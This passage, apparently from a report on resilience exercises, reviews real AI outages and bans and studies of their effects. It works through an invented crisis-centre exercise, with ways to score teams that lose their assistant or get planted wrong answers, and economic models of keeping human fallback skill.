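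The dates of the withdrawal are well documented, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published figures on how many users in security, government or business switched, what they switched to, or what work stopped. Kondratiuk's rehearsal, in which one person moved one task to another company's model, is among the few detailed accounts.

Even so, organisers can borrow two details. The order arrived at 22:21 London time on a Friday, whereas most exercises take place in office hours. It also applied to people by nationality. A supplier that could check its users' citizenship might have cut off only some of them, in which case a multinational team like those in Locked Shields would have lost the AI at some desks and kept it at others. Organisers could block half of a team's accounts and see whether the other half shares its logins, which would break the order in a real case.

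Fable 5 returned to ordinary subscriptions only briefly. From 8 July, Anthropic itself removed the model from them and charged for each use, according to *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026). A team that had rebuilt its work around the model on 1 July needed a new budget a week later. If nobody on duty can approve the payment, the effect is the same as an outage, and an exercise could test that too.

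### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft's email and office services began to fail around midday in the United States on Thursday 12 November, and on Saturday the company said it had restored them for everyone. The failure interrupted the email service Outlook, the meeting and messaging service Teams, and the AI assistant Copilot, according to *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Gupta (2026) also lists the security software Defender in *Microsoft Outlook outage, Teams and Copilot down for nearly 10 hours*, written during the outage.

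The AI assistant therefore failed at the same time as the tools a shift leader would use to tell staff to work without it. If Gupta is right about Defender, some security teams also lost part of their monitoring during those hours. The Associated Press mentions no failures at other AI companies, so a team using another company's assistant probably still had it, although that assistant may have been unable to read the team's email.

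Without the services, British police could not receive crime reports online and asked the public to phone in urgent ones. A judge in Manchester halted a trial and sent the jurors home. The National Pharmacy Association warned customers of delays, and Jeremy Singer, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, said many office workers felt they were having a "virtual snow day". Of these, only the police clearly switched to another channel, while the others waited or worked more slowly. Nobody in the Associated Press report describes going back to paper.

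These reports all come from those affected. The main measurement is from Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about faulty services. It received reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour. It counts people who complained and does not measure how much work they lost. No police force seems to have published how many extra calls it took or how long callers waited. Even a count of answered calls would leave out people who tried the website and gave up without phoning.

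Microsoft traced the failure to an earlier network upgrade that caused trouble only after a later change. On Friday it said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were responsible. An organisation that had to decide on Thursday afternoon whether it could still trust its systems may not have known this.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The best-studied withdrawal of an AI tool began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban on 28 April. Neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere. They used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public contribution.

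Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new software version on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. The usual chance was only 2.4 per cent, so the fall was about one percentage point. The researchers found no clear change in the users' other activity.

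They later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. The ban had no clear effect on overall output. Less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub since 2017, were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these users down. But the chance that a user closed an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day fell by about a third, again from a very low level.

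Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban using 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced users' output by 6.4 per cent and the number of programming languages they used for the first time by 8.4 per cent. The effect on output was strongest among less experienced programmers.

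One team found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, and the other found that they did worse. The difference in study length is probably part of the reason. Bonabi and colleagues argue that programmers design, write, test and revise software in cycles that last longer than four days. The teams also compared Italy with different countries and measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues added up everything the user did in a week. The longer study deserves more weight in planning an exercise about a lasting withdrawal, but neither study can show what happens in the first hours.

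Neither team knew which programmers had used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of those in Italy did, an average fall of 6.4 per cent would mean a fall of about 26 per cent among the users. The ban was also easy to get around. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, still worked in Italy, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. The measured loss is therefore smaller than the loss from having no AI at all. ChatGPT was only about four months old when the ban began, and programmers now hand far more of their work to AI.

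### Outages as natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control takes something away from people at more or less arbitrary times. Short AI outages suit this method because they are frequent and most are unrelated to the work under study.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI, cloud and developer services from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu then compared the outages with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain that logs the release of each new automated trading program and every trade it makes. Wu examined how an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI changed the number of accounts releasing a new program.

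| Day | Accounts releasing a new trading program, compared with usual |
|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 67% |
| One day later | 82% |
| Two days later | 66% |
| Three days later | 123% |

Only the falls in the first and third rows are too large to be explained by chance. Over the four days, about 15 per cent fewer accounts released programs, so some of the missing work was only delayed. Trading by programs already in use did not slow down, and the same people released about as many programs of other kinds as usual. Wu concludes that traders need AI to write new code but not to run existing code.

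Some crisis centre offices use AI to prepare evacuation plans, message templates and other material in advance, which remain available when the AI fails. But the flood desk uses its assistant on every report as it comes in, and a report of a trapped person can't wait three days for a rebound.

Wu infers the link to AI from timing, because the blockchain does not show who uses which AI service or who switched to another one. One result gives reason for caution about this method. During outages in Wu's main sample, forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which other automated programs carry out, fell to about a quarter of their usual number. Those programs should not have needed AI, and Wu does not explain the drop. Such sales come in bursts when prices move, so the outages may have happened during quiet hours.

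*Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) describes a study by Lin Pengkai, Cheng Qiang and Zhao Yue of eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent, starting about 30 minutes after each outage began. Investors had probably been using ChatGPT to digest news, and kept trading for a while on what they had already read. The fall was larger among professional investors than among private ones. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), a later analysis of private investors, found a fall of 5.6 per cent. Both studies measure how much people traded, and trading less does not necessarily mean trading worse.

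Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Wu cites their finding that agents who had used the assistant for several months stayed faster even when it was down, apparently because they had learned from it. This result, the opposite of deskilling, may depend on the job, since these agents still handled every customer themselves. The flood officers only look over what the assistant has already sorted, so they have less chance to learn.

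### What exercises miss

Most exercises are too short. Wu's register includes 709 disruptions of between one and 24 hours at companies that make AI models, averaging about 3.6 hours. A half-day exercise would cover a typical disruption, but people would learn little from it about an order like the one in June or a ban like Italy's. A 20-minute exercise would have ended before the share traders slowed down.

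A long outage also leaves a backlog. On the flood desk, 240 reports arrive every hour and the officers read 90, so after ten hours they have 1,500 unread reports. If the flood then eases and only 60 new reports arrive each hour, officers still working by hand can clear 30 old reports an hour and need another 50 hours to catch up. If the assistant comes back instead, it could send all 1,500 to the fire service and the ambulances within minutes, including many about people already rescued. Microsoft restored its services gradually, which took longer. Organisers usually end play when they restore the tool, but they could learn a lot by continuing for an hour and watching how the team handles the old reports.

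Exercises also rarely show what happens when many organisations want the same substitute at once, a danger UK regulators have raised about banks' backup plans. Real outages should show this, but there is little public evidence. Too much demand caused 19 per cent of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's register, so some AI companies run short of capacity even in ordinary weeks. Researchers could use the register to check whether overloads at one company tend to follow within hours of a failure at another.

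About 95 per cent of the companies' status reports on outages never give a cause, and an exercise can easily copy this. A control cell that tells players why their assistant has stopped usually tells them more than they would know in a real outage.

### What real events hide

One advantage of an exercise is that its organizers can measure a baseline directly. The studies of Italy had to use programmers in France, Portugal and other countries to estimate what Italian programmers would have done with ChatGPT. A county can count how many reports its own officers sort with the assistant the day before the exercise, then compare that with how many they sort without it.

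The control cell also knows exactly when the loss began, which is needed to measure how long a team took to notice. In a real outage the start is often unclear, because a company may post its first notice well after customers notice the trouble, then give an earlier time in a later report. Wu used the earliest reported start and had to merge duplicate notices, such as 35 hourly ones from the Chinese company Moonshot about a single failure.

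The last advantage of an exercise over a real outage is that someone is there to observe it. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit posts from a global ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and finds signs of both emotional attachment and practical reliance. But people who post about an outage are likely to be those it upset most, and their posts don't measure how much work went unfinished.

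Researchers can collect much more detail from a planned withdrawal than from an unplanned outage. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to work without language models for four days and to write in a diary whenever they wanted to use one. The 200 entries describe choices that would not appear in records of output. Some participants put tasks off until the study was over, some accepted poorer writing, and one worked out how long the job now took and did overtime. Several avoided asking other people for help for fear of burdening them. These are the participants' own accounts. The study probably understates the difficulty, since one participant said they would not have joined if they had had a coding assignment that week.

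Organisers who know about these gaps can prepare for the next real outage as they would for an exercise. A county could keep a one-page form at the flood desk on which the shift leader writes when the assistant was last known to work, who noticed the fault, when manual sorting began, and how many reports the officers read and left unread each hour. The form costs almost nothing, and after one outage the county would have figures to compare with its last exercise. If officers read 90 reports an hour in the exercise but only 70 in the real outage, the county should plan its staffing on 70.

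## A worked exercise and how to score it

The outages, exercises and trials below are each useful to organisers who want to withdraw an AI tool, but none combines a realistic crisis, a team that loses its AI, and a count of the work the team did without it.

| Case | What people lost | Who lost it | Warning | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubby, Google's lock service | A service that other programs rely on | Teams across Google | Not published | Whether other services kept working | Teams had come to depend on it; no count |
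| Cyber Storm IX, 2024 | Cloud accounts and other systems, in simulation | More than 200 organisations | They knew the date, not the failures | Observers' notes, questionnaires, debriefings | Eight findings, no team scores |
| Locked Shields, 2026 | Services that attackers broke | 16 teams | Teams expected attacks | Points | A ranking, mostly unpublished |
| UK cloud simulation, 2026 | A cloud company's services, in simulation | Financial firms and authorities | Not published | Not published | Not published |
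| Boeing 747 pilots, 2014 | Autopilot, route computer, fault warnings | 16 airline pilots | Yes, except for the fault warnings | Errors on each task | Hand control mostly held up; 15 of 16 made navigation errors |
| Colonoscopy in Poland, 2021–22 | AI that marks growths | 19 doctors | On or off by date | Share of examinations that found an adenoma | 28.4% before AI, 22.4% without it afterwards |
| Fractions trial, 2026 | Chat assistant | 308 people online | None | Problems solved, against people who never had it | 71% against 77% |
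| School mathematics trial, 2025 | GPT-4 | High-school students | Not reported | Exam scores, against students who never had it | 17% lower |
| Doctors in Pakistan, 2025 | Nothing, but half got flawed advice | 44 doctors | None reported | Marks for diagnosis | 73%, against 85% with sound advice |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | ChatGPT | Programmers in Italy | Hardly any | Code activity, against nearby countries | 6.4% less output in the longer study |
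| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Two AI models | All customers | None | No published figures | Unknown |
| Microsoft outage, November 2026 | Email, meetings, Copilot | Customers worldwide | None | Complaints to a website | No figures on lost work |

The largest events have the weakest public measurements. The trials measured performance much better, but on people who worked alone on short tasks.

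The percentages in the last column also use different baselines, which matters a great deal in the school mathematics trial. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes the trial as having roughly 1,000 students. Those who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48 per cent better during practice than students without it, and 17 per cent worse in the later exam, which everyone took unaided. If the students without AI score 100 both times, the others fall from 148 to 83. About 48 of those 65 points were the tool's contribution, and the other 17 are a loss compared with students who never had it. The split is rough, because practice problems and exams are different tests. If an exercise compares a team only with its own AI-assisted work, managers could mistake the whole 65-point fall for lost skill.

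### Twelve analysts without their assistant

This exercise is invented. Twelve analysts at a national crisis centre sort reports from hospitals, power companies and local councils. The reports run to several pages, so each takes much longer to sort than a message to the flood desk. In a four-hour session with their AI assistant, the analysts sort 240 reports and get 228 (95 per cent) right. In another session, the control cell blocks the assistant without warning, and they sort 100 reports and get 90 right. Performance kept is 90 ÷ 228, or 39 per cent.

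Before the exercise, the centre set its minimum service level at 80 correct reports in four hours, the number it needs to keep the government's picture of the emergency up to date. The team passes by 10 reports, or 12.5 per cent. On the federal doctrine's four-step rating, the team has achieved its objective.

Now suppose the centre buys a better assistant, and the same analysts get 456 reports right in four hours.

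| | Today's AI | Better AI | Better AI, and more work taken on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports with AI | 228 | 456 | 456 |
| Correct reports without AI | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Performance kept | 39% | 20% | 20% |
| Minimum service level | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Margin over the minimum | +10 | +10 | −30 |

Performance kept has halved, although the analysts sort by hand as well as they did before. A manager who saw only the ratio might order training the team does not need. A manager with a target for the ratio could even meet it by refusing the better assistant.

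The ratio is still worth reporting because it shows how large a drop the centre's customers would notice. Ministries used to 456 reports a shift would get 90. Some may have started to rely on the extra reports, or the centre may have agreed to cover a second region because the assistant made it easy. In either case the minimum has gone up, as in the last column, and a team that used to pass now fails by 30 reports without having got worse. The centre therefore needs to review its minimum whenever it takes on new work, and to report both the ratio and the margin.

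Google's advice to its engineers on setting service targets also suits a minimum service level. Google warns against basing a target on current performance. If a centre set its minimum at 90 because of last year's result, the exercise would test whether the team had changed, which is useful to know, but not whether the government would get what it needs. Google also suggests setting a stricter internal target than the published one, so that staff can deal with problems before users notice them. The crisis centre might publish a minimum of 80 and aim internally for 100, in which case the team has met the minimum but not the internal target.

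A single total also doesn't show which reports the team sorted. A team that works in order of arrival could reach 80 and leave the most urgent reports unread, so if some reports matter far more than others, the organisers should mark them beforehand and count them separately.

### Switching, endurance and backlog

The total of 90 also does not show what happened during the four hours. Sixty new reports arrive every hour, about as many as the team can handle with its assistant.

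| Hour after the cut | Sorted | Correct | Reports waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | 30 | 28 | 68 |
| 3 | 26 | 23 | 102 |
| 4 | 22 | 19 | 140 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 140 |

The first-hour figure is low because the team took 20 minutes to start sorting by hand. The organisers have to define before the exercise what counts as starting. The shift leader may have given the order after eight minutes, while the analysts spent another 12 finding the category list and dividing up the work. A commentary by Kathy Hsu in FedScoop describes the same difficulty in joint cyber exercises, where one team may count an alert as a success while another also requires investigation and containment. For the crisis centre, the sensible end point is when most analysts have opened their first report for manual sorting, because no reports are being sorted when the order is given. If the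 organisers also record the time of the order, they can tell whether the delay was in the decision or in the preparation.

The results from the last two hours show fatigue. The minimum of 80 correct reports in four hours works out at 20 an hour, and in the fourth hour the team got only 19 right. If the exercise had ended after two hours, the team would have scored 48 against a requirement of 40, a margin of 20 per cent. Over the next two hours the margin was only 5 per cent. A centre that might have to work without AI for a whole night can't conclude from this result that it would cope. It needs either a longer session or a second shift that takes over midway.

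By the end, 140 reports are waiting. When the assistant comes back, the analysts can again sort 60 an hour, but the backlog won't shrink if 60 new reports arrive every hour. If the emergency eases and only 40 arrive each hour, the backlog falls by 20 an hour and takes seven hours to clear. So a team can pass the four-hour test and still be behind the next morning. The organisers can estimate the delay by dividing the backlog by the team's spare capacity. Spare capacity is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on how well people work without AI. A centre that runs its assisted staff close to the limit every day will recover slowly from any interruption.

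### Scoring an assistant that misleads

How the team handles untrustworthy AI needs its own session and score. On another day, the analysts work with the assistant as usual from 09:00, and it sorts reports correctly for an hour. From 10:00 the control cell makes one in five of its answers wrong. At 11:20 an analyst says the assistant seems to be confusing two regions. At 12:00 the shift leader tells everybody to stop using it.

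Between 10:00 and 12:00 the assistant sorted 120 reports. The control cell had planted errors in 24 of them, and the other 96 were correct. The analysts caught 9 of the 24 errors (38 per cent). They noticed the pattern after 80 minutes and stopped using the tool 40 minutes later.

| Period | Planted errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 11:20, before anyone raised the alarm | 16 | 4 |
| 11:20 to 12:00, after the alarm | 8 | 5 |

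Analysts had corrected four errors before anyone suspected the assistant. Each probably looked like an isolated slip, and nobody added them up. A shared list of corrections might have shown the pattern within the first hour. After the alarm, the analysts caught more than half of the errors, but three got through while people discussed what to do. The 40 minutes also added 40 reports that the team would have to recheck.

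Leach proposes three measures for company boards that also suit this session: the time to detect that an AI system is behaving differently, the time to contain it, and the time to restore validated output. Here detection took 80 minutes and containment took 40. To restore validated output, the analysts would have to recheck all 120 answers by hand, which would take nearly five hours at 25 reports an hour, even if nobody works on new reports. Leach does not regard a system as recovered until someone has validated its behaviour, so the clock should keep running when the assistant returns.

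Leach also recommends a single exercise that combines a silent model failure, a problem at the supplier and a decision to suspend the AI. That sequence is realistic and would make a good final test, but separate sessions are better for a first exercise. A team that loses points in a combined test may have been slow to notice the errors, slow to suspend the AI, or slow at sorting by hand, and each problem needs a different fix.

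Catching errors is only half of the score, because a team that rejected every answer would catch all 24 errors. The organisers also have to count false alarms, which are correct answers that the analysts changed or threw out.

| | This team | A more suspicious team |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 9 of 24 (38%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 of 96 (6%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
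| Sensitivity index, d′ | 1.22 | 0.99 |

The last row uses a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Gan and Gan, whose paper is about keeping people able to check work when an automated checker fails, recommend it for testing reviewers. The formula is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct answers rejected),

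where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. For the first team this gives −0.32 − (−1.53), or about 1.22. A team that guesses scores 0, however many answers it rejects.

On this measure, the suspicious team catches more errors because it rejects more answers of every kind, not because it is better at spotting errors. That may still be the right policy. It rejected 18 more correct answers than the other team and caught 6 more errors, so each extra catch took three needless rechecks, or almost an hour and a half of an analyst's time. That is a small amount of time if an error could send a rescue team to the wrong town, but a large amount if it only puts a report in the wrong folder.

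Organisers can also choose a standard and then work out the d′ it requires. In Gan and Gan's model, catching half of the errors while rejecting 5 per cent of correct answers requires a d′ of about 1.64. Catching 90 per cent of the errors at the same rejection rate requires about 2.93. The crisis centre's team has a d′ well below both.

With 24 errors and 96 correct answers, chance can easily move each team's d′ by about 0.3, so the exercise has not shown which team is better. Gan and Gan calculate an uncertainty of about 0.25 for a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases, and 0.16 with 400 correct cases. Organisers can therefore improve the measurement by adding correct answers, which also makes the errors rarer and the test more realistic. However many cases the test includes, the score covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

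### Swapping the order

In the simplest version of the exercise, the analysts work with AI in the morning and without it in the afternoon. By then they are tired, and the afternoon's reports may be harder. The organisers would wrongly attribute both effects to the loss of the AI.

A crossover design avoids this. The organisers split the twelve analysts into two teams of six and write two scenarios of matched size and difficulty, such as two storms with the same number of reports and the same mix of easy and hard ones. Each team works once with the assistant and once without it, in opposite orders. Suppose they produce these numbers of correct reports:

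| | Morning, first storm | Afternoon, second storm | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| North team | With AI: 118 | Without AI: 41 | 35% |
| South team | Without AI: 49 | With AI: 110 | 45% |
| Both teams | | | 90 ÷ 228 = 39% |

Both kinds of work went worse in the afternoon. The result would have been around 35 per cent if all twelve had followed the North team's order, and around 45 if they had followed the South team's. Each condition appears once in the morning and once in the afternoon, so the combined figure of 39 per cent largely cancels the effects of the time of day and any difference between the storms.

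The first session may still change how people perform in the next, an effect statisticians call carry-over. The fractions trials by Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just lost an assistant do worse than people who never had one. The North team lost its assistant at midday and the South team started the day without it, so their unaided results may also differ for that reason. The North team's situation is closer to a real outage. The organisers could give the South team an hour with the assistant before its unaided session, or hold the sessions a week apart and start both with an hour of AI. Either way, they should publish each team's results as well as the combined figure.

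### Why twelve people give a noisy result

The crossover removes some errors, but twelve people are still a small sample. The analysts averaged 7.5 correct reports each without AI, but one may have managed 13 and another 3. Suppose the typical spread between individuals is three reports and the agency employs several hundred such analysts. Another twelve, drawn at random, would then usually get between 80 and 100 reports right in total, but about one group in six would fall below the minimum of 80. The agency therefore cannot be confident that the next shift would pass, even though this team did.

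A group this size can't reliably reveal small effects. In the larger fractions trial by Liu and colleagues, which analysed 585 people, the two groups were only six points apart, while individual scores in both had a spread of more than 30 points. With only six people in each group, chance would typically have moved the gap by about 20 points.

The 40 minutes it took to stop using the misleading assistant is a single observation, even though twelve people were in the room, because one shift leader made the decision. A different leader might have taken ten minutes or two hours.

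Repeating the exercise helps more than refining a single one. The centre can run short sessions with different shift leaders, use the same scoring at several centres and pool the results, and report a range instead of a single figure. Even so, it should not expect to detect a loss of skill from one test to the next. Gan and Gan calculate that the uncertainty in a skill measurement from 100 errors and 100 correct cases is more than twice the loss they expect in one period. To measure how fast skill declines, they advise longer intervals, more cases or pooling across people.

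The centre also has to repeat the test after fixing a problem, as engineers do on a game day. If it prints the category list on a card so that analysts can start faster, it has to withdraw the AI tools again to find out whether the delay has fallen from 20 minutes to five.

### Lost output, live work and honest results

The exercise has three four-hour sessions, one with the assistant, one without it and one with planted errors. It takes 144 hours of analysts' time, or 288 if the centre holds it twice a year. If each analyst works 1,700 hours a year, holding it twice takes about 1.4 per cent of the team's time.

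Preparing the answers may take more staff time than playing the exercise. Sorting a report by hand takes an analyst about 29 minutes, so one expert would need about 350 hours to write the correct answers for three sets of 240 reports. The centre can save most of this time by using reports from past emergencies whose outcomes are now known, marking a random sample instead of every report, or sharing scenarios with other centres.

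Cutting the AI during live work avoids that preparation, but if nobody makes up the difference, 138 fewer correct reports reach the government in four hours. A safer option is to have two desks work on the same live reports and send out only the results from the desk with the assistant. This takes twice the staff, and the organisers no longer know the right answers in advance. Experts need to judge only the reports on which the desks disagree, but they will miss cases where both desks made the same mistake. That is acceptable for measuring speed but less so for measuring accuracy.

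Staff may reasonably worry about what managers will do with the results. The exercise is meant to reveal when one analyst sorts three reports while a colleague sorts 13, but if the slower analyst gets a bad appraisal, they might swap shifts next time or use a chatbot on a phone. Teams can also prepare for the score instead of the emergency, as some have at Locked Shields. CISA's promise of a no-fault environment at Cyber Storm is one answer, but people should still get help to improve. Gan and Gan suggest applying the reactor operators' rules to people who check work, including a supervised return for those who fall below the minimum. At the crisis centre, a trainer could see individual results and arrange practice, while managers saw only the team's results.

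The shift leader needs similar protection. A leader who stops the assistant after ten minutes because of a false alarm will reduce the centre's output somewhat, and if criticised for it at the next appraisal, will wait longer next time. The after-action report can describe both the early stop and the 40-minute delay as choices made with the information available, and identify what information would have made the choice easier.

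### The economics of a human fallback

As AI fails less often, somebody in the budget office will ask why the centre still pays analysts to practise sorting by hand. Two papers from 2026 model this decision mathematically and reach different conclusions about what happens as AI improves.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, consider a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. The firm decides how much of the work to route through a worker. While the AI works, involving the worker lowers output, because the worker is less good at the task. When the AI fails, output depends entirely on the worker's skill. Skill grows with involvement and fades without it, so the firm gives up some output today to have a better fallback tomorrow. It aims for a skill level s* at which

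W′(s*) = λRπ₂ − λRδ ÷ [β(φπ₁ + γ)].

W′ is the extra wage for a little more skill, and λR is the revenue from a full load of correct work. The AI fails with probability π₁ now and π₂ in the next period. δ is how much output changes when the worker gets involved, φ and γ are how fast skill grows and fades, and β is how much the firm values the future. The first term on the right is what the skill will earn when the AI fails, and the second is the output the firm gives up to build it.

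The formula does not include how well the future AI performs when it works, so for a firm like this, the human fallback loses value if the AI becomes more reliable but not if it only becomes more capable. The crisis centre's better assistant doubled the output with AI and halved performance kept, but the centre had no reason to value its analysts' 90 reports any less. It would have a reason if the assistant also broke down half as often.

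The formula also has the firm stop investing in the skill if the AI's later failure rate is below a threshold. In one example, Singh and colleagues assume that the AI fails 45 per cent of the time now and 35 per cent later. If the later rate drops to 10 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, the right-hand side falls below zero and the firm stops investing. Commercial AI services are down far less than 10 per cent of the time, so the model, taken literally, implies that most organisations should stop practising.

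There are good reasons not to read the threshold so literally. The model counts as failure every case that the AI cannot handle, as well as outages. More importantly, a firm in the model loses only the usual revenue from a task that goes undone, whereas people may die if a report goes unread in an emergency. If a correct report were worth 20 times as much during a failure as on an ordinary day, the same arithmetic would lower the threshold from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, or about 44 hours a year. The model also covers only two periods, assumes that the firm knows how often the AI will fail, and treats each worker separately, whereas a crisis centre does not know its future failure rates and its analysts depend on each other.

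A firm that faces no competition for staff invests most in its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their extra skill adds least to the wage bill. When workers can change employers, firms also use skill-building to attract them, which shifts investment towards the most skilled. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, competition reduces investment, because workers take their skills with them when they leave. A public crisis centre whose best analysts move to private companies loses skills this way, and may train fewer people than the country needs.

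In the model by Gan and Gan, a better AI does reduce investment in people, even if it fails as often as before. The difference arises because Gan and Gan assume that a person's skill also adds information while the automated checker works, so improving the checker makes that skill less useful every day. In a simulation, an organisation with a modest checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors while it works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. With a much better checker, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 per cent, because the organisation has stopped practising altogether. It starts rebuilding as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to six points.

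Which model fits depends on what the analysts do on an ordinary day. If they often correct the assistant or add information it could not have, a better assistant will weaken the reason for keeping them skilled, as Gan and Gan expect. If they mostly approve its answers and stand by, only the failure rate matters. The centre can find out by counting how many of the assistant's answers the analysts change and how often those changes are right.

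Gan and Gan also calculate the cost of a minimum standard, which requires the organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. Organisations with weaker checkers already keep enough skill to meet it, so their costs don't change. For the organisation with the best checker, the standard adds about 15 per cent to the cost of errors and upkeep, or 0.106 in the model's units. The best checker had reduced that cost from 1.203 to 0.701, so the standard would use up about a fifth of the saving, which seems reasonable for a crisis centre.

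These figures are simulated and depend on assumptions that may not hold in a crisis. The simulation assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works, that the organisation knows when the checker has failed, and that nobody is causing errors on purpose. It also assumes that the organisation bears all the harm from its mistakes. If an organisation with a checker of medium quality bears only 30 per cent of the harm, it catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50 per cent. Most of the harm from a crisis centre's errors falls on the public, so somebody outside the centre should be able to challenge its minimum, as UK supervisors can challenge the impact tolerances that banks set for themselves.

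According to Gan and Gan, an organisation does not need to pay for human skill if another checking method still works, if it can safely delay the decision or suspend the service, or if outside experts can arrive in time. People can also lower their threshold for raising an alarm. In the simulation, accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent raises the best-equipped organisation's detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent with no extra training. The crisis centre could do something similar by passing every doubtful report to a senior officer while the assistant is down, if the officer can cope with the volume.

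Retraining people after the AI fails takes effect too late, so a team has to stay above the minimum between exercises. The centre's team sorted 90 reports correctly against a minimum of 80. If its unaided output fell by 5 per cent every three months without practice, it would be at 81 after six months and 77 after nine. To stay above the minimum until an annual test, the team would need to start at about 98. Otherwise the centre has to schedule practice or hold the next exercise within six months.
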